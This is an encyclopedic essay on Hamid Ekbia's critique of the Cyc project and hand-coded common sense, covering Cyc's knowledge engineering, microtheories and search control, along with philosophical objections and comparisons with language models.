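# Hamid Ekbia's critique of Cyc and hand-coded common sense

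## What Cyc was built to do and why Ekbia studied it

Cyc is a long-running project to give computers common sense by writing down, one statement at a time, the everyday facts that people take for granted. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat began it in 1984 at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium in Austin, Texas, that American companies had founded because they feared losing the computer market to Japan. Cycorp, a company Lenat headed, has developed it since the mid-1990s. The name is short for "encyclopedia", but most of the statements in Cyc are too obvious for an encyclopedia to include. Stanford Magazine's *Wise Up, Dumb Machine* (2002) gives "Water is wet" and "Every person has a mother" as examples. Lenat called this shared knowledge "consensus reality".

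Cyc had been running for more than two decades when Hamid Ekbia made it one of the test cases in *Artificial Dreams* (2008), a critique of AI from the standpoint of cognitive science. Ekbia was then teaching information science and cognitive science at Indiana University. He had trained as an electrical engineer, first in Iran and then in Los Angeles, before taking a doctorate in computer science and cognitive science at Indiana, according to Syracuse University's *Hamid Ekbia, PhD, Appointed Director of Autonomous Systems Policy Institute* (2022).

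Ekbia's book devotes a chapter to each of nine approaches to AI and examines most of them through one or two systems, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, the robot Cog and the analogy-making program Copycat. Cyc is his example of "knowledge-intensive AI". His stated goal is to separate the dreams that AI researchers have realised, or could realise, from those that exist only in how people talk about the systems. In the preface, he says he is fascinated by the field's accomplishments and frustrated by its shortcomings, and he credits the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter with cultivating his scepticism toward unfounded claims.

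Cyc was an obvious choice for a book with that goal. The publisher's summary of Ekbia's chapter, *Cyc* (2008), ranks the project among the most ambitious in AI. Ekbia had published on common sense and on context before he wrote the book. He also had a closer view than most critics. Cyc is proprietary, so outsiders mostly depend on second-hand accounts unless they can attend a training session or a demonstration. *Semantic Encyclopedias and Boolean Dreams* (Provo, 2022) notes that Ekbia's book describes such access.

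### Brittle programs and slow knowledge entry

Cyc grew out of the trouble with expert systems, the main success of AI in the 1970s and 1980s. An expert system applies the rules of thumb of specialists in one narrow field. Its builders interview the specialists, write the answers down as if-then rules, run the program, and let the specialists correct its mistakes. For many useful tasks 50 to 1,000 rules were enough for competent work, by the estimate of Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, the paper that sets out the reasoning behind Cyc. (Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, had helped build one of the earliest such programs.)

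MYCIN, an expert system for diagnosing blood infections, once suggested a prior amniocentesis, a procedure that draws fluid from around a fetus, when diagnosing a male patient. It had no rule for inferring that the man could not have been pregnant. Provo takes the case from the anthropologist Diana Forsythe. *Common Sense Reasoning*, Cycorp's own account by Panton, Matuszek and colleagues (2006), gives two more examples of such errors. A loan program approves an applicant who gives his age as 18 and claims twenty years in the same job. A skin-disease program, given the reddish-brown spots on the body of a 1969 Chevrolet, diagnoses measles. The measles story is probably better read as a hypothetical than as a real incident, since Lenat and Feigenbaum wrote in 1987 only that such a program "might" reach that diagnosis.

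This failing is called brittleness. A brittle program works well on the cases its builders had in mind but fails absurdly on cases just outside them. People who reach the limits of their expertise can fall back on more general knowledge. In Lenat and Feigenbaum's example, an engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can use general electronics, memories of other products by the same maker, the analogy between electric current and water in pipes, or the knowledge that switching a device off and on sometimes helps. Similarly, if someone drills a hole through the base plate of a milling machine, people see at once that the machine will still work for large parts but not for small ones that might fall through. A factory scheduling program can't work this out because it represents the machine at a single level of detail, which doesn't include the base plate.

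*CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985), the early paper that presented the project, proposed a large store of general knowledge as the remedy for both brittleness and the slow, laborious entry of knowledge. The store would give a program something to fall back on. It would also make new knowledge faster to add, because a person could copy a similar item and change the details, and a bigger store was more likely to contain a close match. Lenat and his colleagues hoped the program would eventually do part of this editing. Given an analogy between medicine and warfare, it could take a rule about sending infiltrators behind enemy lines and propose a medical counterpart, with bacteria in place of soldiers and drugs in place of weapons.

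### The two premises

Lenat and Feigenbaum turned this diagnosis into two general claims. The Knowledge Principle holds that if a system understands and acts with great competence, it does so mainly because of "the specific knowledge that it can bring to bear", meaning the concepts, facts, methods, models, metaphors and rules of thumb of its field. Roughly, intelligent action depends far more on how much a system knows than on how cleverly it reasons. The Breadth Hypothesis holds that in unexpected situations, intelligent performance often requires a problem solver "to fall back on increasingly general knowledge", to draw analogies "to specific knowledge from far-flung domains", or both.

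Their best evidence for the Knowledge Principle came from Dendral, a program that Feigenbaum and others built to work out the structure of chemical compounds. For the formula C20H43N, the geometry of three-dimensional space alone leaves 42,867,912 candidate structures. Rules about how many bonds each atom can form cut the number to about 14.7 million, and knowledge of mass spectrometry cut it to about 1.3 million. First principles of chemistry removed about 200,000 more, and rules for reading nuclear magnetic resonance data then left exactly one. Each reduction came from adding knowledge of chemistry, not from improving the search technique.

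This is good evidence about chemistry, but it has little bearing on whether a program with a million everyday facts would cope with surprises. The two authors called only the second claim a "hypothesis", because they had less hard evidence for it. They offered cases where programs without general knowledge got stuck, many of them from language. "The box is in the pen" and "The ink is in the pen" need different senses of "pen", and a reader can't tell which from the grammar. Someone who reads that Napoleon died on St Helena and that Wellington was saddened can infer that Wellington outlived him, although this isn't stated.

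Neither the Knowledge Principle nor the Breadth Hypothesis requires anyone to write knowledge out as statements. Knowing how to ride a bicycle might count as knowledge under both. Lenat and Feigenbaum added that requirement separately in their Explicit Knowledge Principle, which says that much of an intelligent system's knowledge must be explicit, partly so that other rules can check it, correct it and generalise from it. They also said that no sophisticated new method of reasoning was necessary. Someone could therefore accept both premises and still doubt that Cyc was the way to act on them.

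### From a sentence to an inference

Lenat's staff began Cyc's knowledge engineering, the work of putting human knowledge into formal statements, by going through encyclopedia articles sentence by sentence. They cared less about the facts on the page than about what the writer had assumed the reader already knew. Lenat called this "automating the white space", according to Stanford Magazine. For example, an article might explain that furnaces consume coke to turn ore into metal without adding that the coke and ore must each be worth less than the metal, since otherwise nobody would bother. A staff member would write that down and then look for its most general form, which is that the products of commercial processes are worth more than what goes into them. The staff also asked what must have happened between one sentence and the next, and what questions anybody could answer after reading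 the article.

Each result goes into the knowledge base as an assertion, one fact or rule in the formal language CycL. At first, CycL described each thing by filling in labelled slots for its properties. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, lists statements that this format handled awkwardly, including "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", which relates three things, "Every married person married someone", and any statement about what somebody believes. So the team moved to an extended form of predicate logic, the standard notation for statements about objects, their properties and their relations.

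The inference engine then combines assertions. Stanford Magazine uses the sentence "George Bush is in Washington". A reader takes it that Bush's foot is in Washington too. A computer needs at least three statements to get there, given here in plain words and in a simplified notation that serves only as an illustration and is not actual CycL:

- Bush is in Washington. In(Bush, Washington)
- Bush's foot is part of Bush. PartOf(BushsFoot, Bush)
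- A part of a thing is wherever the thing is. For all x, y and z: if PartOf(x, y) and In(y, z), then In(x, z)

The engine searches for values that satisfy both conditions of the rule. If x is Bush's foot, y is Bush and z is Washington, the second line satisfies the first condition and the first line satisfies the second. The engine then derives In(BushsFoot, Washington).

Only the first of the three lines was in the text. The second follows from the broader assertions that Bush is a person and that people have feet. The third is the valuable one because it applies to more than presidents and feet, and can also be used to locate the engine of a car or a page of a book. Cyc's builders counted on general rules like this to reduce the number of assertions they had to write. Lenat gives an example with about a thousand occupations. Under one rule, any two occupations are independent of each other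 unless one is a special kind of the other. With that rule and a thousand or so statements such as "Surgeons are doctors", Cyc does not need a million more such as "Surgeons are rarely masons".

Almost none of these statements holds without exception. Bush might have lost a foot. A man standing in a doorway can be in the room with one heel in the corridor, so even the rule about parts is only usually right. CycL therefore marks most assertions as either true by default or true without exception, and new information can override a default. If someone enters that Bush has lost a foot, the second line no longer holds and the conclusion loses its support. When arguments conflict, the engine compares them and, other things being equal, prefers a rule without exceptions to a default, as Panton and colleagues explain. They also show part of Cyc's explanation of why the Earth cannot run a marathon,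 which is that inanimate objects cannot. Statements that contradict each other outright, such as "Vampires don't exist" and "Dracula is a vampire", go into separate microtheories, which are sections of the knowledge base with their own background assumptions.

### Why the hand-coding had to come first

Cyc's developers planned to enter only part of its knowledge by hand. In the first of three stages, people would slowly hand-code a large and broad knowledge base. In the second, the program would acquire most new knowledge by reading texts and absorbing databases, with people helping with the hard parts. In the third, having reached the limits of human knowledge, it would make discoveries by running its own research projects.

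Lenat came to this order through his work on machine learning. In the 1970s and early 1980s he wrote two programs that learned by discovery. AM started with about a hundred simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred rules of thumb for exploring them, and it arrived at the idea of prime numbers by itself. Its successor, Eurisko, designed the unorthodox fleets with which Lenat won a national war-game tournament two years running. Both programs eventually stalled. Lenat and Feigenbaum blamed the small stock of knowledge the programs began with, and compared them to a campfire too small and too far from the trees to start a blaze. *When Will Machines Learn?* (Lenat 1989) draws the general lesson that learning happens at the fringe of what one already knows, so a program with little knowledge learns slowly.

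Lenat saw two ways to get a machine past that point. One was to reproduce whatever evolution has built into a newborn child, give the machine a suitable body, and let it play, bump into walls and go to kindergarten. The other, which he chose, was to "prime the pump" by writing down what everybody knows.

Lenat argued that a program could not get its first common sense by reading, because reading already requires some. He contrasts "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence" with the same sentence ending "because they advocated violence". The word "they" means the police in the first and the demonstrators in the second, and only someone who knows a little about police and demonstrations can tell. Hand-coding was meant to supply the common sense a program needed before it could learn more by reading.

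Panton and colleagues give another reason, that books do not contain the knowledge, since nobody writes down that people who die stay dead. The two reasons have different consequences. If the circle is the only obstacle, hand-coding can stop once the program reads well enough to continue alone. If the knowledge is missing from texts, better reading will not supply it, and people would have to enter far more of consensus reality by hand before they could stop. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought 20 to 50 per cent of it might be enough, based on an admitted guess that useful analogies are spread evenly over what people know. They also expected Cyc to help fill gaps by proposing analogies of its own.

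Lenat and Feigenbaum justified the order of the stages with a sketch of three curves. The rate of hand-coding stays roughly flat as the knowledge base grows. The rate of learning from language starts near zero and climbs, then drops at the frontier of human knowledge because there is no one left to ask. Discovery starts slowest and keeps accelerating. Each stage begins where a new curve overtakes the old one. Lenat and Feigenbaum had not measured these curves, and they wrote that only building the system would show their true shape. They described the evidence as "overwhelming" for the Knowledge Principle and "strong" for the Breadth Hypothesis, but saw only a "moderate" basis for the three stages and "suggestive" evidence that anyone could complete them before the century ended. The publisher's summary of Ekbia's chapter opens with the stages and their deadlines, the part of the plan they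 were least confident in.

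## Can common sense be written down as facts and rules?

The first stage of Lenat's timetable, on which the rest depended, assumed that people can write common sense down. Ekbia's criticism starts with that assumption. In the prologue to his book, he lists eight approaches to AI and gives each a pair of slogans, saying that intelligence "is nothing but" one thing and "has nothing to do with" another. For the knowledge-intensive approach, intelligence is nothing but knowledge and has nothing to do with control structure, the part of a program that decides what to do next. He adds that none of these all-or-nothing claims holds up in practice.

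The slogan exaggerates Lenat's position, since the Knowledge Principle holds only that competence comes mainly from knowledge. But the later history of Cyc supports Ekbia on control structure, because the facts were of little use without a good way of choosing what to do with them. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), Lenat and the psychologist Gary Marcus describe how the team first looked for one fast, general method of reasoning over everything in the knowledge base, which they call a trap. The team instead wrote specialised reasoning modules, about 20 by 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. One handles chains of location, such as whether Austin is in the Milky Way, and another balances chemical equations. The general theorem prover, which could in principle work on any problem, timed out on more than a million queries in a row. The team quietly switched it off around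 2013, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

### The argument from explicit knowledge

The objection to the "nothing but knowledge" half of the slogan goes deeper. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Cyc represents only explicit knowledge, which is knowledge that someone can state in sentences or formulas.
2. Common sense includes abilities that nobody can state in that form.
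3. Therefore no number of added assertions will give Cyc the whole of common sense.

This layout is reconstructed from separate passages of Ekbia's chapter that Provo cites. Ekbia himself writes that systems like Cyc share a "limitation to explicit forms of knowledge" (p. 128). Lenat and Feigenbaum would hardly have objected, since they had made explicitness a principle. The dispute is over what common sense includes, and on that question Ekbia draws on other people.

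According to Provo, Ekbia reports on p. 100 Hofstadter's view that common sense is a general ability and style of thinking rather than a kind of expertise. Hofstadter called the hope of formalising it a "Boolean dream", after George Boole, the nineteenth-century mathematician who turned logic into algebra. This view contradicts Cyc's design. Lenat wrote in 1995 that one can think of Cyc as an expert system whose domain "spans all everyday objects and actions". If Hofstadter is right, everyday life can't be mastered as one more domain, because someone could memorise every fact about kitchens and still react badly when a pan catches fire.

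On p. 101 Ekbia summarises what critics of expert systems had said against the idea that all knowledge can be formalised. Provo gives his list:

- Knowledge is a social and cultural product.
- Knowledge is not self-evident, and people have to interpret it.
- People are unaware of much of what they know.
- Much knowledge lies in bodily skills and social know-how, not in anyone's head.
- What people think, what they say and what observers see them do are related in complicated ways.

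Most of these points show that knowledge engineering is hard, not that it is impossible. If knowledge varies between cultures, Cyc's builders have to choose whose knowledge to enter, but they can still enter it. If people don't notice what they know, or describe their own behaviour badly, interviews will miss things that a patient observer might find. The point about interpretation is a more serious objection if the ability to interpret rules isn't itself a set of rules. The sociologist Harry Collins argued that it isn't, and that people acquire it by growing up in a culture, as Provo explains. The point about bodily skills also bears directly on the second premise, because a skill may not be something that sentences can express.

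The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus did most to develop that idea. He and his brother Stuart wrote in 1986 that people acquire know-how from practice, and that it "is not accessible to us in the form of facts and rules". In 1992 he added that the background knowledge people rely on consists largely of skills for dealing with things and people. Alison Adam, a feminist critic of AI, traced Cyc's approach to a philosophical tradition that values "knowing that" something is the case over "knowing how" to do something, and so neglects the body's part in knowledge. In the prologue, Ekbia describes Dreyfus's view and credits philosophical critics with adding to the field's vigour, without adopting their arguments as his own.

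The argument from know-how has a gap. Dreyfus's evidence is that skilled people can't state what they know, but the second premise requires that nobody can state it. Few cyclists could explain how they keep their balance, yet engineers have written equations for it and built machines that ride. Such a machine also needs motors and sensors, so the critics are still partly right. But the fact that cyclists can't explain their skill is weak evidence that nobody else could write it down.

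### Copeland's gold buckle

The philosopher Jack Copeland (1997), in *CYC: A Case Study in Ontological Engineering*, looked at how Lenat and his colleague Ramanathan Guha had defined substances such as gold. They treated a substance as the set of all its instances, so gold was the set of all gold nuggets, rings, necklaces and teeth.

Copeland tests this on the sentence "The substance gold is valuable", which implies that if his belt buckle had been gold, it would have been valuable. Under Lenat and Guha's definition, the sentence has to mean that every member of the set of gold things is valuable. The buckle is not gold, so it isn't in the set, and the translated sentence implies nothing about it. The two sentences have different consequences, so they can't mean the same thing. Adding the imaginary gold buckle to the set doesn't help. Gold melts at a slightly different temperature in some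 possible situations, so once the set includes imaginary objects, one can no longer assert that every instance of gold has the same melting point.

He also objects that einsteinium did not exist until people made it, whereas sets are timeless, and that if all the gold in the universe vanished except for Copeland's teeth, the substance gold would be the same thing as the set of his teeth. Treating gold as one big scattered object with many parts solves some of these problems, because such an object can come into existence and have an owner. The buckle problem remains, since the scattered object contains only actual gold.

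This error looks repairable. Cyc's builders could drop the set and enter a default rule that anything made of gold is valuable. Cyc can already reason within a microtheory whose assumptions are false in reality. As Lenat and Marcus explain, it can name several Jedi in its Star Wars microtheory without contradicting its real-world assertion that there are none. So someone could set up a microtheory in which the buckle is gold, and the rule would give the right answer.

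This repair would also require Cyc's builders to mark which rules apply to imaginary cases. The rule about gold carries over, but even if everything in a certain drawer is valuable, it doesn't follow that the buckle would have been valuable if it had been in the drawer. Philosophers have argued since at least the 1940s about what distinguishes the two kinds of rule.

Copeland found a similar fault in how Cyc represented causes. Its builders stored "X causes Y" as an if-then statement labeled "causal". In standard logic, an if-then statement is true whenever its second half is true. So when Freddie squashes a french fry with his fork, the statement "If Dan's foot comes down on the french fry, the french fry squashes" is true. Because feet can squash french fries, nothing prevents that statement from being labeled "causal", and Cyc could then infer that Dan caused the squashing. Copeland thought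 a proper analysis of "if" would be hard to find.

Copeland's examples are evidence that writing common sense down correctly takes more philosophical work than Lenat had planned for. They don't show that it is impossible in principle, since Copeland states each missing piece of knowledge in plain English, and he didn't claim that they do. He thought the project might collapse under the difficulty of the task and leave everyone "little the wiser" about whether its basic assumptions were true.

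Lenat's practical answer was to stop looking for a single correct theory of substance, time or cause. His team instead wrote several microtheories that together covered the common cases. One of Cyc's assertions is that if you cut a lump of peanut butter in half, each half is a lump of peanut butter, whereas half a table is not a table. Copeland predicted that such shortcuts would do little harm in a small knowledge base but would disrupt a large one. Cyc has since grown from about a million assertions to tens of millions, and the main problem Lenat and Marcus report is slow reasoning, not bad definitions. Their report is weak evidence against the prediction, because Lenat was not a neutral witness.

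### Lenat's defence of hand-coding

Lenat replied to the critics that much so-called tacit knowledge is merely unstated. Lenat and Marcus illustrate this with a sentence about a horse that someone led into a barn "while its head was still wet". Readers know that the head belongs to the horse. If "head" is changed to "roof", "its" refers to the barn. Whoever notices this can write down that horses have heads and barns have roofs, then add that a horse has only one head, that two horses don't share a head, and that a horse keeps the same head all its life. The staff then generalised such facts. "Different horses don't share a leg" can become "different physical objects don't share physical parts", but it should go no further, because different objects can share an owner or a price.

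People rarely say any of this, but they can easily say it when asked. Cyc's staff even captured some expert know-how in a similar way. When Cyc reached the right answers too slowly, they showed its chain of reasoning to people who did the task quickly and asked how they avoided such cumbersome steps. The answer often became a new reasoning module, so the know-how went into Cyc as a procedure rather than an assertion.

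Still, the method is biased toward the knowledge people need for reading, because it begins with sentences that readers understand. It misses knowledge that makes no difference to the meaning of any sentence. Lenat and Marcus concede that English may be unable to express what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener, but they add that many applications need little or no ability to see or handle things. That is a fair defence of Cyc as a product, but it doesn't support the claim that all common sense can be written down, because knowing how to use a can opener is part of common sense.

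Lenat also argued there was no alternative to hand-coding. Nobody had found a short formula for intelligence, and he dismissed the hope of getting common sense from machine learning with little effort as a search for a "free lunch". In 2016, after learning programs had mastered several board games, he still believed they would be flawed without some hand-coded knowledge, according to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016).

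### Having knowledge and using it

By 2023 the main rival to hand-coding was the large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text by predicting what comes next. Lenat and Marcus argue that explicit reasoning offers something such models lack. Their example is a person who sees their daughter take her first step. Cyc can infer that the person is smiling from six everyday rules, including that people love their children, that a loved one's achievement makes you happy, and that happy people smile. The inference engine assumes that the person is not smiling and combines the rules until it reaches a contradiction. The result is a strong argument rather than a proof, because each rule has exceptions. But anyone who doubts the answer can inspect every step and see where each rule came from, which may matter more than fluency in medicine or law.

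Lenat and Marcus found that a language model of the time could give the answer that Romeo commits suicide at the end of the play, and then the answer that there was no way to know whether he dies during it. They proposed that Cyc check a model's answers for nonsense and supply truths too obvious for anyone to have written down, while the model drafted new assertions for Cyc. An early trial showed that the drafts would need a lot of checking. When they asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model, to translate into CycL a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain day, its translation had the date touching the object.

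The proposal leaves open whether a store of truths, however well checked, amounts to common sense. Brachman and Levesque, computer scientists who had spent their careers on knowledge representation, think it doesn't. In *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021), they define common sense as the ability to use ordinary, everyday knowledge effectively in pursuing practical goals. In their view, Lenat and most other researchers in the area concentrated on the knowledge and neglected its use. They credit Cyc with its library of reasoning modules but compare it to a calculator, because the user decides what to ask and how to use the answer, while the calculator has no goals to which the answer could matter. People follow routines for much of the day and use common sense when something unusual interrupts one. No one had worked out how a machine should notice such an interruption and choose what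 to think about next.

This objection is close to Hofstadter's view of common sense as an ability and fits Ekbia's remark about control structure. It is better than the argument from tacit knowledge because it doesn't depend on whether any knowledge is impossible to state. It would hold even if Lenat's staff had written down every everyday fact without error. It is also less damaging, because Brachman and Levesque expect a future system to build on Cyc's assertions, and their argument is compatible with writing the missing control structure as an ordinary program.

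### The evidence from language models

In 1995 Lenat asked whether Cyc was necessary or whether something simpler would do, and answered that the question "will be settled empirically". Language models have now shown that a large part of everyday competence does not require Cyc. Lenat had claimed that statistics could not resolve the word "they" in his sentences about the police and the demonstrators. Models trained on text now routinely resolve such pronouns without anyone having entered a rule about demonstrators. Panton and colleagues were right that writers seldom state common sense, but a program can evidently recover much of it from what they do state.

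*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent measure of how far this goes. It gave 18 models 544 questions, some with pictures, that people can answer without special training. The researchers kept only questions on which a failure would look absurd, which makes the exam close to a test of brittleness. The selection also favored people over models, because at least one model had failed each question during development, and the researchers dropped the original questions that fewer than three of four human raters could solve.

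The five best models nevertheless answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. Individual human raters, working without calculators, scored 90.8 per cent on the original questions from which the researchers built the rest. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and under the strictest measure of consistency, a model passes a group only if it answers every variant correctly four times. The same five models averaged 85.8 per cent on that measure. Part of the drop occurs because one wrong answer in sixteen fails the whole group, and the human raters never faced the same requirement. But critics of expert systems would have recognised some of the errors. In 8 per cent of wrong answers, a model accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle and missed the detail that the researchers had changed.

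Only 16 of the 544 questions are in the commonsense and physical reasoning category, so the overall scores mostly measure other simple skills, such as counting, reading pictures and following instructions. Errors of visual perception caused 73 per cent of wrong answers across all 18 models. More reasoning before answering helped far less with pictures than with text. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its consistency score rose from 55 to 97.5 per cent on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67 to 70 per cent on visual ones. Lenat and Marcus had a related doubt about vision, naming what a cat looks like as one of two things they doubted English could express.

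These results show that hand-coding is unnecessary for much of what Cyc was meant to provide. That doesn't mean explicit knowledge could never have been enough, since Cyc might have fallen short only because the work was slow and expensive. The results also don't refute everything Dreyfus argued. A language model's knowledge is spread over billions of numbers that nobody wrote as facts and rules, which is roughly what someone who distrusted that approach might have hoped for. In the prologue, Ekbia notes that Dreyfus had grown more sympathetic to connectionism, the branch of AI from which these models descend.

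The results count against critics who held that common sense requires a body. The models in the exam have never carried a cup or bumped into a wall, yet the best of them answer easy questions about the everyday world about as well as people do. The results don't rule out the narrower claim that some bodily skills can't be reduced to sentences, because the exam tests only written answers, not physical tasks such as opening a can.

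## Context and relevance in a formal knowledge base

Even knowledge that people can easily put into words poses a problem for a formal knowledge base, because most everyday statements are true only in some situations. One of Cyc's assertions is that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. As Lenat noted in his 1995 article, this can be wrong during heart surgery, and in total darkness you can't see noses either.

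The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith turned this into an objection to Cyc in 1991. Provo reports that he faulted its makers for ignoring context, as traditional logic does. Smith held that a statement's meaning can't be separated from the purposes it serves in reasoning, conversation and social life. He also distinguished ambiguity from indexicality. A knowledge base can list the few senses of an ambiguous word such as "pen", but it can't list everything an indexical word such as "now" refers to, because the reference changes on each occasion. According to Provo, Ekbia summarises Smith's objection on p. 124 as saying that Cyc's way of making knowledge explicit fixed meaning independently of context.

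Lenat's own history of the project supports Smith's criticism as it applies to early Cyc. His staff first had to strip each assertion of as much context as possible and put it into one common pool. Lenat (1998), in *The Dimensions of Context-Space*, dates the introduction of contexts to 1989, when Cyc passed 100,000 rules and the team was struggling to fit every new one into the same flat "world". Provo places it after Smith's criticism. Either way, Smith seems to have been judging the older design.

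### How microtheories keep contradictions apart

Cyc keeps "Vampires don't exist" and "Dracula is a vampire" in separate microtheories, one about the real world and one for the novel. In a single pool they would produce a contradiction, and in standard logic a contradiction lets a program derive anything at all. The separation works roughly like this:

1. The novel's microtheory inherits assertions from more general ones. Lenat puts the share of objects, events and relationships in *Dracula* that follow the same rules as in reality at 99.9 per cent, so what Cyc has on horses, doors and mothers carries over without anyone entering it again.
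2. Every question comes with a microtheory. If someone asks whether there are vampires, the answer is no in the real-world microtheory and yes in the novel's.
3. To use an assertion outside its home, the engine adds any assumptions that the two microtheories don't share. "Dracula is a vampire" becomes "If the novel is true, Dracula is a vampire", which contradicts nothing.

Lenat calls the last step "lifting". In one of his examples, a microtheory about infantry combat, where people are men by default, contains the rule that almost everyone over 30 has a wife. When this rule is lifted into a context about people in general, it has to become "almost every male infantry soldier over 30 has a wife". This partly answers Smith, since what "everyone" means now depends on the setting, but somebody has to describe the setting in advance.

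The same method lets Cyc contain rival scientific theories. Doug Foxvog, a former ontological architect at Cycorp, explained in a reply to John Sowa's *Doug Lenat, the Cyc Project, and Permion Inc* (2026) that users create a context for their project and choose which theories it inherits. One project can reason with relativistic physics and another without it.

### Truth and relevance in time

By 1998 Cyc had thousands of contexts, and Lenat judged the first version of the scheme inadequate. Lifting statements from one context into another took so much computation that the team allowed only trivial cases of it. If a rule was in one context and the fact it needed was in another, Cyc might fail to answer a question asked in a third.

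His remedy was to describe a context by its position on twelve dimensions, including time, place, culture, topic, level of detail, and whose beliefs or wishes are at issue. A context about driving cars by day in rural America in the 1920s could then be specified by five dimensions (date, type of time, location, type of place and topic), without a name and perhaps without a list of assumptions. Even ten positions on each of the twelve dimensions would give a trillion possible contexts.

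Time in effect counts as two dimensions, one for truth and one for relevance. Lenat's example is "Bill Clinton is the President of the USA", which is true in a context for 1997 and false in one for 1900. Adding the date, as in "Bill Clinton is the President of the USA during 1997", makes the statement true at all times, including the year 9999 and, in Lenat's view, 1900, when nobody knew it. But the statement is relevant for only a small part of the timeline, and nobody in 1900 acted differently because of it.

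An assertion about who held office in 1997 is relevant when someone asks Cyc who could have vetoed a bill that year, so the engine should try it early. The engine should leave it aside for a question about vetoes in 1900, where using it would waste time but would not be a logical error. Relevance also differs from truth because a statement and its negation can both be irrelevant, whereas one of them must be true at any moment.

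According to Provo, Ekbia applauds Cyc's multidimensional contexts on p. 124, using truth and relevance in time as his example, and sees in them a move toward understanding inference as a process rather than something static. An example in Lenat's paper fits that reading well. Someone who steps outside in the morning and finds a baby or a gun on the doorstep is suddenly in a larger context, and their next inferences, for instance about the police, will enlarge it further, so what is relevant changes as they reason. In 1998, though, much of this was a design that Lenat expected to work, and he had no measurements showing that it did.

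### Where an assertion belongs

Ekbia qualifies his praise by writing that "the most serious problem" is relevance, meaning "in what context an assertion belongs" (p. 123, quoted in Provo). Lenat would have agreed that this was hard, since he wrote that it may take a person longer to place an assertion than to think of it.

People don't notice most of what their statements depend on. For the rule "If it's raining outside, carry an umbrella", Lenat lists more than twenty conditions. The person must be alive, have a free hand and be going outdoors soon. The wind must be weaker than a hurricane, somebody must have invented the umbrella, and people there must use it against rain and not just sun. He compares the feeling of having found every condition to a programmer's belief that the last bug is gone.

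Placing assertions in contexts carelessly leads to wrong answers. Contexts that are too broad collect irrelevant assertions, while contexts that are too narrow force the engine to lift assertions from other contexts at almost every step. Lenat hoped that Cyc would place many assertions itself. For example, an assertion that mentions a car probably concerns a time after the car was invented. Yet 25 years later, Lenat and Marcus reported that people still checked by hand which microtheories each new assertion belonged in.

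Cyc's builders have also disagreed about what belongs in the most general context. Lenat wanted "precious little" there, because every other context inherits it, and he complained that staff kept going back to putting everything in it. Foxvog wrote in 2026 that after he left, Cycorp moved many statements about what kind of thing an individual is into that context. He considers this a major mistake because, for example, Bilbo Baggins is not a hobbit in all possible worlds.

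Alison Adam argues, as Provo also reports, that common sense is more seamless than any set of separate contexts. She adds that giving a view its own context is a judgement about its standing. Cyc might have one context for capitalism and another for Marxism but none for feminist economics that counts women's unpaid work. Cycorp could quickly add that context, so this objection is more about whom its staff listen to than about formal logic. The point about seamlessness is harder to answer. Lenat's dimensions partly answer it, because someone can adjust a setting slightly without switching to a separate context.

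### Finding what matters among 21.7 million assertions

Even if every assertion were in the right context, Cyc's engine would still have to find the few relevant to a question. Sharma, Witbrock and Goolsbey studied this search in *Controlling Search in Very Large Commonsense Knowledge Bases* (2016), when Cyc held 21.7 million assertions. The engine works backward, looking for a rule whose conclusion would answer the question and then trying to establish that rule's conditions, which may require further rules. Many rules can apply at each step, so the number of possible paths multiplies quickly.

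Some of these paths are absurd. Asked which smaller events make up a birthday party, the engine could end up reasoning about the absorption of photons, because a rule about photon absorption also concludes that one type of event is part of another. Cyc restricts what can fill each place in a rule, but here the restriction allowed any type of situation, including a birthday party.

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Cycorp, gave the engine two guides learned from experience. The first drew on cases in which a rule had succeeded. If a rule about locations had worked for Minneapolis, Rochester and Anaheim, the engine would try it late for a question about the inside of a plant cell. The second used 2.5 million samples from earlier searches to predict how many answers a line of search would yield, based on features such as how many rules the engine had already tried. Both guides changed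 only the order in which the engine explored its options, without removing any assertions.

The researchers tested the guides on 3,748 queries, with a limit of five minutes for each:

| Queries | Answered without the guides | Answered with both | Total time without | Total time with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military (307) | 48% | 99% | 13.7 hours | 0.8 hours |
| Biology (1,705) | 64% | 96% | 55.0 hours | 4.0 hours |
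| Other, including common sense (1,736) | 26% | 92% | 100.8 hours | 6.8 hours |

This is a large improvement, with an average speedup of 14 times. But Cycorp's engineers and programmers had written the queries for their own projects and tests, so the knowledge base probably contained the answers to most of them. The engine might do worse on questions from outsiders. Without the guides, it still failed on about three-quarters of the group of queries that included common sense, although Cyc had used contexts for more than 25 years by then.

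### An engineering cost or a limit in principle?

Provo connects Ekbia's remark about relevance with the frame problem in AI. In its original form, the problem is how a program can work out what an action changes and what it leaves unchanged. Provo cites the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, who distinguishes two broader versions. The computational version concerns how a program could limit its reasoning to what is relevant without taking impossibly long. The epistemological version concerns how sentence-like statements could capture relevance at all, when almost any fact might matter.

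The computational version of the relevance problem looks like an engineering problem, at least for the kinds of question Cycorp cared about, since a few learned guides cut the search time by more than 90%. Their method also bears on the epistemological version, because the numbers that steer the search came from a record of which searches had succeeded, rather than from hand-written assertions about birthdays or photons. Ekbia was right that relevance remained a problem after Cyc had contexts, but part of the solution was to add statistics to the formal system while keeping its logic.

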